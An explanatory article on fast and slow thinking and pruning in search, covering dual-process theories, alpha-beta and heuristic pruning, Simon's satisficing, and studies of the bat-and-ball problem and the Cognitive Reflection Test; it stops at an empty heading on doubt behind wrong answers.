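# Fast and slow thinking, and when cutting thought short leads to error

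## What are fast and slow thinking, and what is pruning?

Fast and slow thinking are two ways people arrive at answers. In fast thinking, which psychologists call intuition, an answer comes at once because the situation resembles one the person already knows. In slow thinking, which they call deliberation, the person works the answer out by holding several things in mind and going through them in order. A dual-process theory is an account of how the two interact. Pruning, a term from the study of search, means leaving part of a set of possibilities unexamined. Research on pruning and research on fast and slow thinking developed largely separately, but both bear on how much a person thinks before settling on an answer and whether more thought would have changed the result.

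The standard illustration of fast and slow thinking is a problem about a bat and a ball. In the version from *Cognitive Reflection and Decision Making* (Frederick, 2005), the two cost $1.10 together, the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball, and people have to work out the price of the ball. The answer that springs to mind is 10 cents, but then the bat would cost $1.00, which is only 90 cents more than the ball. The right answer is 5 cents, which makes the bat $1.05 and the total $1.10.

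Ten cents is a lure, a wrong answer that comes to mind at once and seems right. Part of its appeal may be that it meets one of the problem's two conditions, since a dollar and 10 cents do make $1.10. Checking the answer takes a few seconds and requires only subtraction, yet many university students never do it.

Not every problem has a lure. Frederick's contrasting example is finding the square root of 19,163 to two decimal places (138.43). No answer comes to mind at once, so a person can answer only if they know a procedure and have the patience to carry it out.

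### What makes a thought intuitive

Psychologists attached a long list of features to each kind of thinking. They described intuition as fast, unconscious, associative and prone to bias, and deliberation as slow, conscious, rule-based and correct. *Dual-Process Theories of Higher Cognition* (Evans and Stanovich, 2013) uses very few of these features to define the two kinds. Evans and Stanovich had each built a dual-process theory, and both had come to think the lists were harmful.

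They define intuition by its autonomy. An intuitive process runs when its trigger appears, whether or not the person wants it to. It also uses little working memory, the limited capacity for holding information in mind and operating on it. Examples include recognising a teacher who walks into the classroom and reading a familiar word.

Deliberation loads working memory and makes hypothetical thought possible. To reason about something that may not be true, a person has to keep the supposition separate from what they believe, which Stanovich calls cognitive decoupling. For example, to check the answer of 10 cents in the bat-and-ball problem, a person supposes that the ball costs 10 cents, works out what the bat would then cost, and compares the result with what the problem requires. Mental simulation, which is running a model of a situation in the head to work out what would happen, needs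 the same separation on a larger scale.

The remaining features are correlates, which means that they often accompany one kind of thinking but do not define it. Deliberation is usually slower than intuition, but people can also deliberate quickly and casually, so a fast answer does not prove that someone used intuition. Similarly, a time limit in an experiment makes deliberation less likely but does not rule it out. Consciousness is a less reliable guide than speed, because theorists dispute what it is, and Evans and Stanovich hold that both kinds of thinking have conscious and unconscious aspects. They also class bias as a correlate.

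As a result, deliberation has a fairly unified definition, while intuition includes emotional reactions, inborn specialised abilities, habits, and rules practised until they become automatic. Evans had already conceded this in an earlier review, *Dual-Processing Accounts of Reasoning, Judgment, and Social Cognition* (Evans, 2008), where he allowed that sceptics might find only "one conscious working memory system and everything else". Some critics go further and doubt that there are two kinds of thinking at all.

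### From Wason's cards to two systems

The idea that there are two sorts of thinking is ancient. Its modern form in the psychology of reasoning owes much to the four-card selection task, a puzzle that Peter Wason devised in the 1960s. Four cards show A, D, 3 and 7, and each has a letter on one side and a number on the other. The rule is that if a card has an A on one side, it has a 3 on the other. People are asked which cards they must turn over to find out whether the rule is true. The answer is A and 7, because only a card with an A and a number other than 3 could break the rule. About one person in ten gets this right. Most choose A and 3, or A alone.

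Wason and Evans studied the puzzle in a 1975 paper whose title, by Evans's account, contains the first use of the term "dual process" in this field. People tended to pick whichever cards the rule named, which is known as matching bias. When asked for their reasons, the participants never mentioned this and talked about proving the rule true or false. Wason and Evans concluded, in this early version of the theory, that an unconscious process had made the choice and conscious reasoning had justified it afterwards.

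Two decades later, *The empirical case for two systems of reasoning* (Sloman, 1996) described an associative system, which works by similarity and by what has occurred together in time, and a rule-based system, which works on symbols with logical content. Sloman held that the two can produce different solutions to the same problem at the same time, and that the rule-based system can suppress the associative one, but never completely.

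By then there were a dozen or so theories, each with its own pair of names. Stanovich proposed the neutral labels System 1 and System 2 in a 1999 book so as not to favour any of them, though Frederick credits the pair to Stanovich and West (2000), *Individual differences in reasoning*. Daniel Kahneman's 2011 bestseller, *Thinking, Fast and Slow*, introduced the labels to general readers. Evans and Stanovich had meanwhile stopped using them because they thought the labels wrongly suggested that the brain has exactly two systems.

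The theories differ not only in the names they use but also in when they say each process starts. In a serial theory, which Evans named "default-interventionist", intuition produces a default answer and deliberation may or may not intervene afterwards. Kahneman, Evans and Stanovich all hold versions of this view. In a parallel theory, such as Sloman's, both processes start together and any conflict between their results has to be resolved. For example, when a person answers "10 cents" to the bat-and-ball problem and moves on, they may never have begun the calculation that leads to 5 cents on the serial view, whereas on the parallel view they began it at the start but still gave the quick answer.

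Evans and Stanovich object that if fast and slow thinking ran in parallel, the fast process would have to wait for the slow one before their answers could be compared. They add that working memory is too limited for people to commit it to every passing question. These objections make a parallel design look inefficient, but they don't show that the parallel account is false. They also leave open a possibility that the serial account tends to hide, that intuition itself might sometimes supply the logical answer.

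### Trees of possibilities

Unlike working out the price of a ball, many decisions require a sequence of choices, and how good the first choice is depends on what can follow it. Researchers represent such a problem as a decision tree, which contains every sequence of choices and outcomes that could follow from the present situation. Planning means simulating some of these sequences and choosing the action that looks best.

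Planning is difficult because the number of possible sequences of decisions grows so quickly. Kuperwajs, Russek and colleagues (2026) explain in *Looking deeper into the algorithms underlying human planning* that a person who must make *N* decisions in a row, with *K* options at each, faces *K* to the power *N* sequences. Three options over four steps give 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 81 sequences, and over eight steps they give 6,561. Chess offers about 35 moves in an average position, so two moves by each player produce about 1.5 million lines of play. Nobody examines all of them, so the useful question is which ones a person can safely leave out.

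Exact pruning removes only branches that provably cannot change which option comes out best. The best-known exact method for two-player games is alpha-beta search, which Marsland (1986) describes in detail in *A Review of Game-Tree Pruning*. Suppose a player is choosing between moves A and B, the opponent has three replies to each, and higher numbers are better for the player.

| Move | What each reply leaves the player | Value of the move |
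|---|---|---|
| A | 5, 8, 6 | 5 |
| B | 2, unexamined, unexamined | at most 2 |

The opponent will answer A with the reply that is worst for the player, so A guarantees 5. The player then looks at B and finds that the first reply leaves only 2. The opponent can always choose that reply, so B is worth at most 2. It is worth exactly 2 if the other replies leave 9 and 7, and minus 3 if one of them leaves minus 3. A is better in every case, so the player can stop examining B. The player never learns B's exact value, but showing that B is worse than A takes much less computation. The name comes from two bounds that are updated during the search: alpha is the least the player can already count on, and beta is the most the opponent will allow.

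How much work pruning saves depends on the order in which the player examines the moves. If the player had started with B, there would have been no 5 to compare it with, and the player would have had to examine all six replies. When the best move comes first at every point, a tree with *W* moves per position and an even depth *D* requires only 2*W*^(*D*/2) − 1 final positions instead of *W*^*D*. For three moves and four steps, that is 17 instead of 81, and for chess at the same depth, it is 2,449 instead of 1.5 million. The guess about where to look first therefore affects how long exact pruning takes, but not its accuracy.

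The guarantee is only that the pruned search gives the same result as a full search of the same tree with the same scores. If the scores are wrong, or the decisive event lies one step beyond where the search stops, both searches make the same mistake.

A heuristic is a rule that reaches an answer by using only part of the available information. Heuristic pruning drops a branch without proof that it is worse, based on a cue that usually, but not always, marks a poor one. The most common cue is a bad first step. Suppose one plan loses 3 points and then gains 10, while another gains 1 and then 1 again. Someone who discards any plan that opens with a loss will choose the second and finish with 2 points instead of 7. A chess player following the same rule would reject a queen sacrifice that forces checkmate.

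Marsland called this sort of cutting, known in computer chess as forward pruning, "error prone and dangerous", but explained that programmers kept doing it because it made the tree so much smaller. The chess programs of the time considered every move for the first few layers and only the more likely ones beyond that.

Whether a cut is exact or heuristic can depend more on the problem than on the rule. A traveller comparing total fares can safely abandon a route once its first legs cost more than a complete route already found, because no later leg will have a negative price. If later legs might bring refunds, the same rule could discard the cheapest route. Kuperwajs and colleagues report that people do cut unpromising branches when they plan. To detect this, experimenters have built tasks in which an early loss leads to a larger gain.

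### Good enough

Exact and heuristic pruning both serve a search for the best option. The economist and psychologist Herbert Simon proposed giving up that aim. In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), he objected that economic theory assumed calculations that, as far as he could see, nobody performs in a choice of any complexity. His alternative is to set an aspiration level, which separates satisfactory from unsatisfactory outcomes, then examine the options one at a time and take the first that meets it. This is now known as satisficing (Giarlotta and Petralia, *Simon's bounded rationality*, 2024), though Simon wrote only of "satisfactory" alternatives in the 1955 paper.

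Simon gave the example of a homeowner who considers $15,000 an acceptable price and takes the first offer above it. He acknowledged that $25,000 is better than $16,000, but noted that offers often arrive one at a time and the seller has to answer each before seeing the next.

Simon showed that the lowest offer a seller should accept on any day equals the amount the seller can expect from waiting and choosing well afterwards. Suppose each day brings one offer, equally likely to be $14,000, $16,000 or $18,000, and the seller must accept whatever comes on the last day. The last day's offer averages $16,000, so on the day before, the seller should refuse anything less. By following that rule, a seller with two days left can expect about $16,667, so a seller with three days left should accept only $18,000.

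The calculation requires the probabilities of all future offers, which real sellers rarely know. Simon thought sellers start high, watch the offers that come in, and adjust. More generally, the aspiration level rises when satisfactory options are easy to find and falls when they are scarce.

Stopping at a good enough option can greatly shorten a search. Simon tried this on two middle-game chess positions, looking for a clearly winning line instead of the best one. Eight moves by each side allow roughly 10^24 legal continuations, and Simon needed to examine fewer than 100. These are his own rough estimates from two positions, but no plausible correction would close a gap that large. A player who has found a forced mate also loses nothing by stopping there, since finding another wouldn't improve the result. A house seller who accepts an offer above their minimum, however, may miss a higher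 one.

### Where quick answers and cut branches meet

Research on intuition and research on search both deal with when a person stops thinking. Someone who writes down "10 cents" and moves on stops before starting a search, while someone who sets aside the queen sacrifice has started a search and stops only part of it. In Simon's terms, 10 cents is a satisfactory answer by too lax a standard, because it meets the condition on the total but the person hasn't checked the condition on the difference.

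Planning ahead requires mental simulation, which Evans and Stanovich treat as part of what defines deliberation. People therefore prune while they deliberate, and a slow, careful thinker can still miss the best option because an early cut removed it. Intuition may even determine what people deliberate about. In Evans's 1989 theory, rapid processes select whatever seems relevant, and people then reason only about that selection. In the card puzzle, these processes would exclude the 7 before anyone had reasoned about it.

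People can also choose without searching the tree. In model-free choice, a person relies on values learned from past rewards, while model-based choice means looking ahead with a model of what each action leads to. Kuperwajs and colleagues describe model-free choice as quick but dependent on previous experience, which is also a fair description of much intuition.

Intuitive answers can still be correct. *Advancing theorizing about fast-and-slow thinking* (De Neys, 2023) gives two examples: an educated adult knows at once what half of $100 is and whether a toddler should drink beer. Dual-process theorists mostly study conflict problems, in which the lure differs from the answer that logic or probability requires. This focus makes intuition look worse than it is.

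De Neys describes another example. A small tray holds 10 marbles, one of them red, and a large tray holds 100, nine of them red. Drawing a red marble wins a prize. Many people choose the large tray because it has more red marbles, although the chance of winning is 9 per cent with the large tray and 10 per cent with the small one. If both trays held the same number of white marbles, this heuristic would lead people to the right tray just as effortlessly.

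Wason's puzzle changes in a similar way when the rule is that anyone drinking beer in a bar must be over 19. Most people then see straight away that they should check the beer drinkers and the under-age customers, which corresponds to choosing A and 7.

So the accuracy of intuition depends heavily on where people use it. Evans and Stanovich call an environment benign when it offers useful cues that people have had practice with, and hostile when it lacks them. An environment can also become hostile when someone arranges cues to profit from how people respond to them, as in Evans and Stanovich's examples of advertisements and supermarket floor plans.

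## Why do people give quick wrong answers?

On the classical account, people give a quick wrong answer when their intuition supplies the answer to an easier question and they accept it without checking, because checking takes effort. This fits the bat-and-ball problem well, but people who answer "10 cents" may instead not know how to work out the price, or may have misread the problem. If they just didn't check, a prompt is enough to correct them, but more time to think won't help if they can't do the sum.

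### Answering an easier question

In *Representativeness Revisited* (2002), Kahneman and Frederick called the first failure "attribute substitution". A person trying to judge one attribute of something instead reports a related one that comes to mind more readily, without noticing the switch. In his Nobel lecture, *Maps of Bounded Rationality* (2002), Kahneman gives the example of someone estimating what proportion of long-distance relationships break up within a year. Few people know the figure, so they may go by how easily they can think of couples who split up quickly.

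Good evidence for substitution comes from experiments in which one group judges the hard attribute and another judges the easy one. Kahneman describes a study he ran with Amos Tversky about a fictional graduate student, Tom W., who was tidy, rather dull and given to corny puns. One group ranked nine fields of study by how closely Tom resembled a typical student in each. Another group, all graduate students in psychology, ranked the fields by how likely Tom was to be studying them. The description suited the less popular fields, but the experimenters told the second group that it came from dubious personality tests Tom took at school, so a sensible ranking would have favoured the popular fields. Instead, the two groups' average rankings had a correlation of 0.97, where 1 is perfect agreement.

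In the bat-and-ball problem, the easier question leaves out the words "more than the ball". If a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1.00, the ball costs 10 cents. Andrew Meyer and Frederick later found signs that most people reach the wrong answer of 10 cents by subtracting $1.00 from $1.10, according to the cognitive scientist Nick Byrd in *The Bat And Ball Problem 20 Years Later*. The process is quick and easy, but people can often describe it, so it is not wholly unconscious.

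Substitution can also explain belief bias, the tendency to accept an argument because its conclusion is believable. One example is the syllogism "All flowers need water; roses need water; therefore roses are flowers." On this account, many people call the argument valid because they replace the hard question of whether the conclusion follows from the first two statements with the easy one of whether roses are flowers. A person can check the argument by replacing roses with cats. All flowers need water and cats need water, but cats are not flowers, so an argument of this form can lead from true statements to a false conclusion. To think of this check, a person has to set aside what they know about roses and consider only what follows from the first two statements.

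Substitution explains why people come up with a wrong answer, but not why they fail to correct it. Kahneman compares this failure to a mistake people make in judging distance. Distant mountains look blurred, so blur is a useful cue to distance, but haze makes mountains look farther away than they are. People can see the haze and could allow for it, but they mostly don't. Kahneman thinks they check their own first answers just as loosely. When an answer comes easily and they feel confident in it, they have little reason to look again.

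### Misreading the problem

People who answer as though four words were missing may not have taken those words in. Kahneman doubted this as a general explanation, because educated people know that probability differs from resemblance. He thought they understood the question but didn't notice that they were answering a different one.

The online essay *The Bat and Ball Problem Revisited* describes a 2013 draft in which Meyer, Spunt and Frederick asked people to recall the wording of the bat-and-ball problem, to test whether misreading explained the errors. Of those who had answered 5 cents, 94 per cent recalled the problem correctly, compared with 61 per cent of those who had answered 10 cents. Misreading may account for some of the errors, but most people who answered 10 cents could still repeat the condition that their answer violates. Settling on 10 cents may also have distorted some people's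 memory of the question.

Drawing attention to the missing words helped only a little. Printing "more than the ball" in bold raised the share of correct answers from 24 to 29 per cent. Printing the easier problem alongside the real one, so that people could see the difference, raised it to 35 per cent.

*Bats, balls, and substitution sensitivity* (De Neys, Rossi and Houdé, 2013) compared the bat-and-ball problem with a version that doesn't tempt people to substitute an easier question. People who gave the tempting wrong answer were less confident in it than in their answer to the other version. If they had simply mistaken one problem for the other, they should have been equally sure of both answers.

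A few people misunderstand the problem in a way that bold type would not correct. *The Bat and Ball Problem Revisited* quotes readers of a magazine article who objected that the ball could just as well cost 3 or 4 cents, because the bat would still cost more than a dollar. They seem to have read "$1.00 more than the ball" as "more than $1.00", which would give the problem many answers.

### Failing to check

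Frederick made the bat-and-ball problem the first item of the Cognitive Reflection Test, which is meant to measure whether people stop to question an answer that comes to mind at once. In one of the other two items, five machines take five minutes to make five widgets, and people must say how long 100 machines would take to make 100 widgets. The tempting answer is 100 minutes, but each machine makes one widget in five minutes, so the correct answer is five minutes. In the other, a patch of lily pads doubles in size every day and takes 48 days to cover a lake, and people must say how long it took to cover half the lake. The tempting answer is 24 days, but the correct answer is 47.

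Many people who fall for these lures could probably have done better. Half of a group of 93 Princeton students missed the bat-and-ball problem, and it's hard to believe they couldn't do the arithmetic. Frederick also found that people did much better on a problem in which a banana and a bagel cost 37 cents and the banana costs 13 cents more than the bagel. (The bagel costs 12 cents.) The numbers are more awkward, but no answer comes to mind right away, so people have to work it out. Those who fell for the bat-and-ball lure also thought the problem was easier than the solvers did. They guessed that 92 per cent of people would get it right, while the solvers guessed 62 per cent.

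In *The Cognitive Reflection Test as a predictor of performance on heuristics-and-biases tasks* (2011), Toplak, West and Stanovich valued the test as a measure of people's reluctance to put effort into thinking. It records how people perform when a wrong answer is tempting, unlike a questionnaire, which records only how thoughtful they believe they are.

If people go wrong because they stop thinking too soon, hurrying them should produce more errors. In *Rapid responding increases belief bias* (2005), Evans and Jodie Curtis-Holmes asked people to judge syllogisms, and gave some of the people a deadline. Those with a deadline relied more on whether they believed the conclusion and less on whether it followed. This suggests that some people use extra time to overcome belief bias, but it doesn't show that sound reasoning is always slow. In *A diffusion model analysis of belief bias* (2021),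 Schubert, Ferreira and colleagues cite recent results that challenge the assumption that it is.

A deadline also shows only what happens when people think less than they would choose to. To find out whether thinking more would help, Lawson, Larrick and Soll (2020), in *Comparing fast thinking and slow thinking*, gave online participants 12 problems, mostly about probability and statistics. They told one group to give the first answer that came to mind and another to reflect deeply before answering. A comparison group worked at its own pace and had only to give its best answer.

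| Instruction | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Give the first answer that comes to mind | 52.2% |
| Give your best answer | 58.9% |
| Reflect deeply before answering | 61.6% |

People told to reflect scored about nine points higher than people who hurried, mostly because hurrying lowered scores. They scored only 2.7 points higher than people working at their own pace, and that difference was no longer statistically significant once the researchers allowed for how well each group knew the relevant rules.

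People can ignore an instruction to reflect, so a large reward is a stronger test of whether errors come from a lack of effort. For *Cognitive Biases* (2023), Enke, Gneezy and colleagues tested 1,236 university students in Nairobi. Some could earn a bonus of about $1.30 for a correct answer and others about $130, which was more than a typical participant's monthly income. The larger bonus made people think for about 40 per cent longer. On two items from the Cognitive Reflection Test, it raised the share of correct answers from 38 to 48 per cent. A lack of effort therefore explains some of the errors, but about five-sixths of them remained with the larger bonus.

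The same bonus did not clearly improve performance on the other tasks, which included Wason's card puzzle and problems about base rates (how common something is to begin with). Sixty-eight experimental economists and Harvard students had predicted, on average, that raising the bonus from the small amount to the large one would improve performance by about 25 per cent.

### Not knowing how

One of the base-rate problems suggests why extra time may not help. About 1 per cent of 40-year-old women who attend screening have breast cancer. The test is positive for 80 per cent of women who have cancer and for 9.6 per cent of those who don't. If a woman tests positive, how likely is she to have cancer? Out of 1,000 women, 10 have cancer, and 8 of those 10 test positive. About 95 of the other 990 also test positive. So only 8 of the 103 women who test positive have cancer, or 7.8 per cent.

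In the two base-rate problems that gave percentages in this way, only 11 per cent of answers came within five points of the right figure. Someone whose first answer is 80 per cent can reread the problem many times without seeing that they need to count the healthy women who test positive. Enke and colleagues suggest that people need the right way of looking at such a problem more than extra effort. Across their tasks, a person who spent one more minute on a question was only about one percentage point more likely to get it right.

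Lawson, Larrick and Soll measured this kind of knowledge directly. One of their problems describes Linda, a former philosophy student who cares deeply about discrimination. Most people rank it as more probable that she is a bank teller and active in the feminist movement than that she is a bank teller. That can't be right, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. To find out who knew this rule, the researchers had earlier asked whether a car is more likely to have Bluetooth speakers, or to have Bluetooth speakers and be green. The car question requires the same rule, but nothing in it makes the wrong answer tempting.

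Each rule had two of these plain questions. Among people working at their own pace, those who answered both correctly later solved 68.5 per cent of the matching problems, while those who missed both solved 26.5 per cent. Knowing the particular rule does not explain all of this 42-point gap, since people who know one rule tend to know others. Knowing a rule irrelevant to the problem went with a gap of about 31 points. Still, the relevant rule made more difference, and a reflective disposition helped people more if they knew that rule.

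The Cognitive Reflection Test has a similar weakness as a measure of reflection. Sinayev and Peters point out in *Cognitive reflection vs. calculation in decision making* (2015) that its items require both numerical ability and a willingness to question the first answer, so a low score could come from a lack of either.

*The Bat and Ball Problem Revisited* argues that the items also differ in what it takes to solve them. Its author saw the answers to the widget and lily-pad problems at once but had to work through the bat and ball laboriously every time. The author's explanation is that a mathematical or scientific education builds intuition for ratios and exponential growth, whereas schools teach simultaneous equations mainly as a formal procedure. If so, someone can score two out of three without stopping to think. This is one person's experience, but the items did differ in difficulty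 across 118 studies, in which 32 per cent of people solved the bat-and-ball problem, 40 per cent the widgets and 48 per cent the lily pads.

The same sum can be easier in another form. One reader suggested asking how wide each margin is if a centred block of text is 100 columns wide, or 110 with its margins. The answer is 5, as in the bat-and-ball problem, but here it's obvious that there are two margins and that the extra 10 columns have to be split between them.

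### When people learn that 10 cents is wrong

Telling people that their answer is wrong can help to separate carelessness from inability, because someone who merely failed to check should then be able to correct it. Meyer and Frederick tried many kinds of hint in *The formation and revision of intuitions* (2023), which reports 59 studies with more than 72,000 people.

Mild hints had little effect. One version raised the total to $110 and the difference to $100, and asked people to consider whether the answer could be $5. Most still answered $10, according to *The Bat the Ball and the Hopeless* (2023), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution. Byrd reports that almost half of the online participants stuck with 10 cents even after the experimenters told them it was wrong. In the 2013 draft, only 13 per cent did so after a similar hint, so the share who persist evidently varies between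 studies.

Meyer and Frederick divide people into the reflective, who solve the problem on the first try, the careless, who correct themselves after the warning, and the "hopeless", who are unable or unwilling to find the right answer even then. The last label combines two very different conditions. In the most extreme version, the experimenters gave the answer as $5 and told people to enter 5, and 23 per cent still got it wrong. These errors can't be failures of arithmetic, because the task no longer required any. Some of these people may not have been reading, and others may have suspected a trick. Marginal Revolution suggests a version with money at stake, in case some were joking, but says that joking probably doesn't explain the results.

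Another possibility is that people check their answer, but too loosely. In the $110 version, the lure leaves a difference of $90, which is fairly close to the required $100. Meyer and Frederick found that many people kept their first answer even when simple arithmetic contradicted it, especially if the answer was approximately correct. This complicates the classical account, in which deliberation mostly fails because people don't begin it, since these people considered the evidence against the lure and still kept it.

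### Reflection or arithmetic?

Yigal Attali and Maya Bar-Hillel argued in 2020 that the Cognitive Reflection Test was only a maths test. They then joined Meyer, Frederick and Kahneman in an adversarial collaboration, in which researchers who disagree design a study together. In *Cognitive reflection is a distinct and measurable trait*, Meyer, Attali and colleagues (2024) gave 4,407 people eight problems with lures, followed by eight ordinary maths problems of similar difficulty from the Graduate Record Exam, an American test for graduate school applicants.

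| Problem with a lure | Correct answer | Lure |
|---|---|---|
| A drill and a hammer cost $330, and the drill costs $300 more. What does the hammer cost? | $15 (26%) | $30 (67%) |
| A dog and a cat weigh 100 pounds together, and the dog weighs 86. What is the difference? | 72 pounds (40%) | 14 pounds (54%) |
| A chick doubles in weight daily and weighs a pound on day 12. When did it weigh half a pound? | Day 11 (55%) | Day 6 (29%) |
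| A toaster costs $100 at 20% off. What is its full price? | $125 (37%) | $120 (38%) |
| Rachel is the 15th tallest and 15th shortest girl in her class. How many girls are there? | 29 (29%) | 30 (34%) |
| Thirty elves wrap 30 gifts in 30 minutes. How long do 40 elves take to wrap 40? | 30 minutes (36%) | 40 minutes (59%) |
| Jack drinks a bottle of cider in 6 days and Jill in 12. How long does one last them together? | 4 days (31%) | 9 days (19%) |
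| Of 60 apples, green ones are a third as common as red. How many are green? | 15 (14%) | 20 (66%) |

The percentages are the shares of people who gave each answer. On the drill and hammer problem, about nine in ten wrong answers were the lure. On the cider problem, fewer than three in ten were, which suggests that many people didn't know how to combine the two rates. So even a test built around lures partly measures mathematical skill.

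The researchers then compared how well the two tests predicted people's answers on four other scales. An arithmetic scale tested plain calculation. A belief scale measured how far people accepted evolution and rejected religion, the paranormal and impressive-sounding sentences with no meaning. A preference scale covered choices about delayed rewards and gambles. The last scale had eight questions that contained lures but needed little or no maths.

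| Scale | Weight of the lure test | Weight of the maths test |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 0.22 | 0.51 |
| Beliefs | 0.29 | 0.17 |
| Preferences | 0.23 | 0.09 |
| Lures without maths | 0.46 | 0.12 |

A weight of 0.46 means that, among people with the same maths score, those one standard deviation higher on the lure test scored 0.46 standard deviations higher on the scale. The lure test was the better predictor of everything except arithmetic, which the maths test predicted better. If the lure test measured only mathematical ability, it should not have had this advantage on questions that involve almost no maths.

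However, the two abilities overlap heavily. After correcting for measurement error, Meyer and colleagues estimated that the lure test had a correlation of 0.88 with both the maths test and the scale of non-mathematical lures. They acknowledge that their strongest claims depend on such corrections.

The researchers also gave participants an unexpected second chance, showing them which problems they had missed and letting them try again. If the lure test's predictive power came from mathematical ability, removing careless mistakes should have made the test a better predictor. If it came from a disposition to question one's first answer, the second chance should have made the test a worse predictor, because people no longer had to notice their errors themselves.

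The second chance did weaken the score's link to preferences and non-mathematical lures. When both scores were in the same analysis, the first score had a weight of 0.28 for preferences and the corrected score only 0.02. For non-mathematical lures, the weights were 0.48 and 0.08. The corrected score had the larger weight for arithmetic, at 0.55 compared with 0.11 for the first score. This is good evidence that a disposition to reflect is distinct from mathematical skill, since what people noticed unprompted predicted things that their corrected answers did not. The result for beliefs supports that view less, because the two scores predicted them about equally well.

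When people were told which of their answers were wrong and given a second chance, their average score rose only from 2.7 to 3.9 out of 8. They corrected fewer than a quarter of their errors, and a failure to notice mistakes can't explain the errors that remained. The corrected score was closely related to performance in arithmetic, which suggests that many of these people lacked the skill to find the right answer, although some may not have cared enough to try again.

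## Can intuition follow logic without deliberation?

Meyer and Frederick call people who solve the bat-and-ball problem on the first try "reflective", which implies that they thought of 10 cents, doubted it and then worked out the right price. But some of them may have thought of 5 cents first. If so, they had nothing to correct, and the classical account doesn't explain their success.

De Neys uses the name "exclusivity" for the assumption that the logically correct answer to a conflict problem can come only from deliberation. Conflict problems have a lure, a tempting wrong answer, and on this assumption intuition supplies only the lure. Exclusivity is compatible with adults knowing without effort that 9 is more than 1, and with people deliberating and still getting the answer wrong. Theories of moral judgement often make a parallel assumption, that deliberation produces the decision to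 sacrifice one person to save five and intuition produces the refusal.

Some early evidence seemed to support exclusivity. People who solve conflict problems take longer on average than people who fall for the lure, and they tend to score higher on tests of cognitive ability. In *Slower is not always better*, for instance, correct answers to the bat-and-ball problem took longer than the 259 answers of 10 cents. But an average time doesn't show the order of someone's thoughts. A person who took half a minute to reach 5 cents may have started on the algebra straight away, without ever considering 10 cents. To test exclusivity, researchers had to find out what people would answer before they could deliberate.

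### Asking for two answers

In 2011, Thompson, Prowse Turner and Pennycook asked people to answer each problem twice, first with whatever came to mind and then after as much thought as they liked. People rarely changed their answers, so those who were right at the end had mostly been right at the start. However, the experimenters had only told people to be quick with the first answer, so some may have deliberated anyway.

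Later versions of this two-response method make deliberation harder. In *Adieu Bias*, a study of French speakers, for example, participants briefly see a grid of nine squares, four of which contain dots, and have to memorise the pattern. They then see a reasoning problem and have three seconds to answer it. Next they pick the pattern they saw from a choice of four. Finally they answer the same problem again, without the memory task or the time limit. Deliberation uses working memory, so remembering the dots should leave little capacity for deliberation.

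To avoid an arbitrary deadline, Bago and De Neys (2017) based the three-second limit in *Fast logic?* on reading time. They asked one group of people just to read the problems and click on any answer. This took 2.9 seconds on average for one type of problem and 2.6 for the other, so a three-second limit leaves little time for anything but reading. Earlier studies had used longer problems, which needed a deadline of about 12 seconds.

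Bago and De Neys ran four online experiments with about 100 people in each. The first relied on instructions alone, the second added the deadline, the third used the dots without a deadline, and the fourth combined the deadline and the dots. Half the problems were syllogisms, whose conclusions could be believable but invalid, or unbelievable but valid. The other half were base-rate problems. In one, a study includes 5 clowns and 995 accountants, Person L is funny, and participants must decide whether L is more likely to be a clown or an accountant. The description suggests a clown, but there are 199 accountants for every clown, so L is more likely to be an accountant unless funny people are at least 199 times as common among clowns as among accountants.

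With two answers to each problem, four patterns are possible. The table gives their frequencies on conflict problems, averaged over the four experiments.

| First answer | Final answer | Syllogisms | Base rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 42.3% | 30.0% |
| Wrong | Right | 6.0% | 10.1% |
| Wrong | Wrong | 48.1% | 56.7% |
| Right | Wrong | 3.6% | 3.2% |

When people's final answer was right, their first answer had already been right 87.6 per cent of the time on syllogisms and 74.8 per cent of the time on base-rate problems. If exclusivity were true, nearly everyone who ended up right would have started out wrong.

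The classical account is still partly right. People most often gave a wrong answer and stuck to it. Occasionally they switched from a wrong answer to a right one, and when they did, they spent longer on the second answer, as we would expect if deliberation corrected the first.

People might also have been right at first by luck, since each question had only two options. Control problems, in which the tempting answer is also the correct one, help to show how much luck can explain. Someone who always takes the tempting answer gets every conflict problem wrong and every control problem right, while someone who guesses gets about half of each right. Any mixture of the two should therefore produce success rates that add up to about 100 per cent. On syllogisms, first answers were right 46 per cent of the time on conflict problems and 77 per cent on control problems, a total of 123. On base-rate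 problems, the figures were 33 and 92, a total of 125. Some of the right first answers were probably lucky, but something else in the problems also led people towards the correct answer.

In *The Smart System 1* (2019), Bago and De Neys repeated the test on the bat-and-ball problem, which had done the most to popularise the classical account. Across seven studies, many of the people who solved the problem after deliberating had already solved it under time pressure and memory load. Bago and De Neys suggest that these people deliberate to verify an answer they already have.

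In *The smart intuitor*, Raoelison, Thompson and De Neys found that cognitive capacity correlated more strongly with getting the first answer right (0.44) than with correcting a wrong first answer (0.22). This suggests that being good at such problems depends more on having the right intuition than on overriding a tempting wrong answer.

De Neys reports the same pattern in moral dilemmas. People who decide after deliberating that one person may be sacrificed to save five usually gave that answer in their first response too.

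### Can three seconds rule out deliberation?

No time limit can prove that people didn't deliberate, as De Neys concedes, because dual-process theories don't specify how many seconds or how much memory load would make deliberation impossible. A defender of exclusivity can always answer that the test left room for deliberation.

The syllogisms in *Fast logic?* are particularly open to this objection. The three seconds began only when the conclusion appeared, after people had seen the first premise for four seconds and the second for two. A quick reasoner could have used that time to work out what the premises implied. The base-rate problems gave people less time to reason in advance, because the numbers appeared together with the question.

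If deliberation had produced the correct first answers, making it harder to deliberate should have made those answers rarer. On syllogisms, people were right both at first and on reflection in 35 per cent of answers when they had only been told to be quick, and in 50 per cent when they had a deadline and a dot pattern to remember. On base rates, the figures were 27 and 33 per cent. The experiments used different people, so the increases may not mean much, but neither figure fell. De Neys adds that tighter deadlines and heavier loads usually leave the results unchanged, and that supporters of exclusivity had relied on the same kinds of constraint when these seemed to favour their view.

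Exclusivity could still be true if people can deliberate within three seconds while remembering a pattern of dots. But deliberation would then be much less demanding than it is in the classical account, and it would be harder to explain why so many people avoid it.

It is less certain how many correct answers come this quickly. In *The Bat And Ball Problem 20 Years Later*, Byrd says Meyer and Frederick accept that some people solve the bat-and-ball problem without reflecting, but aren't convinced that most solvers do. Byrd and his colleagues asked people to think aloud while solving problems with tempting wrong answers. Depending on the problem, about 20 to 80 per cent of correct answers came without any sign of reflection, and the higher rates were for the bat-and-ball problem. But people may not voice every thought, so this method could miss those who checked their answers silently.

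### Doubt behind wrong answers

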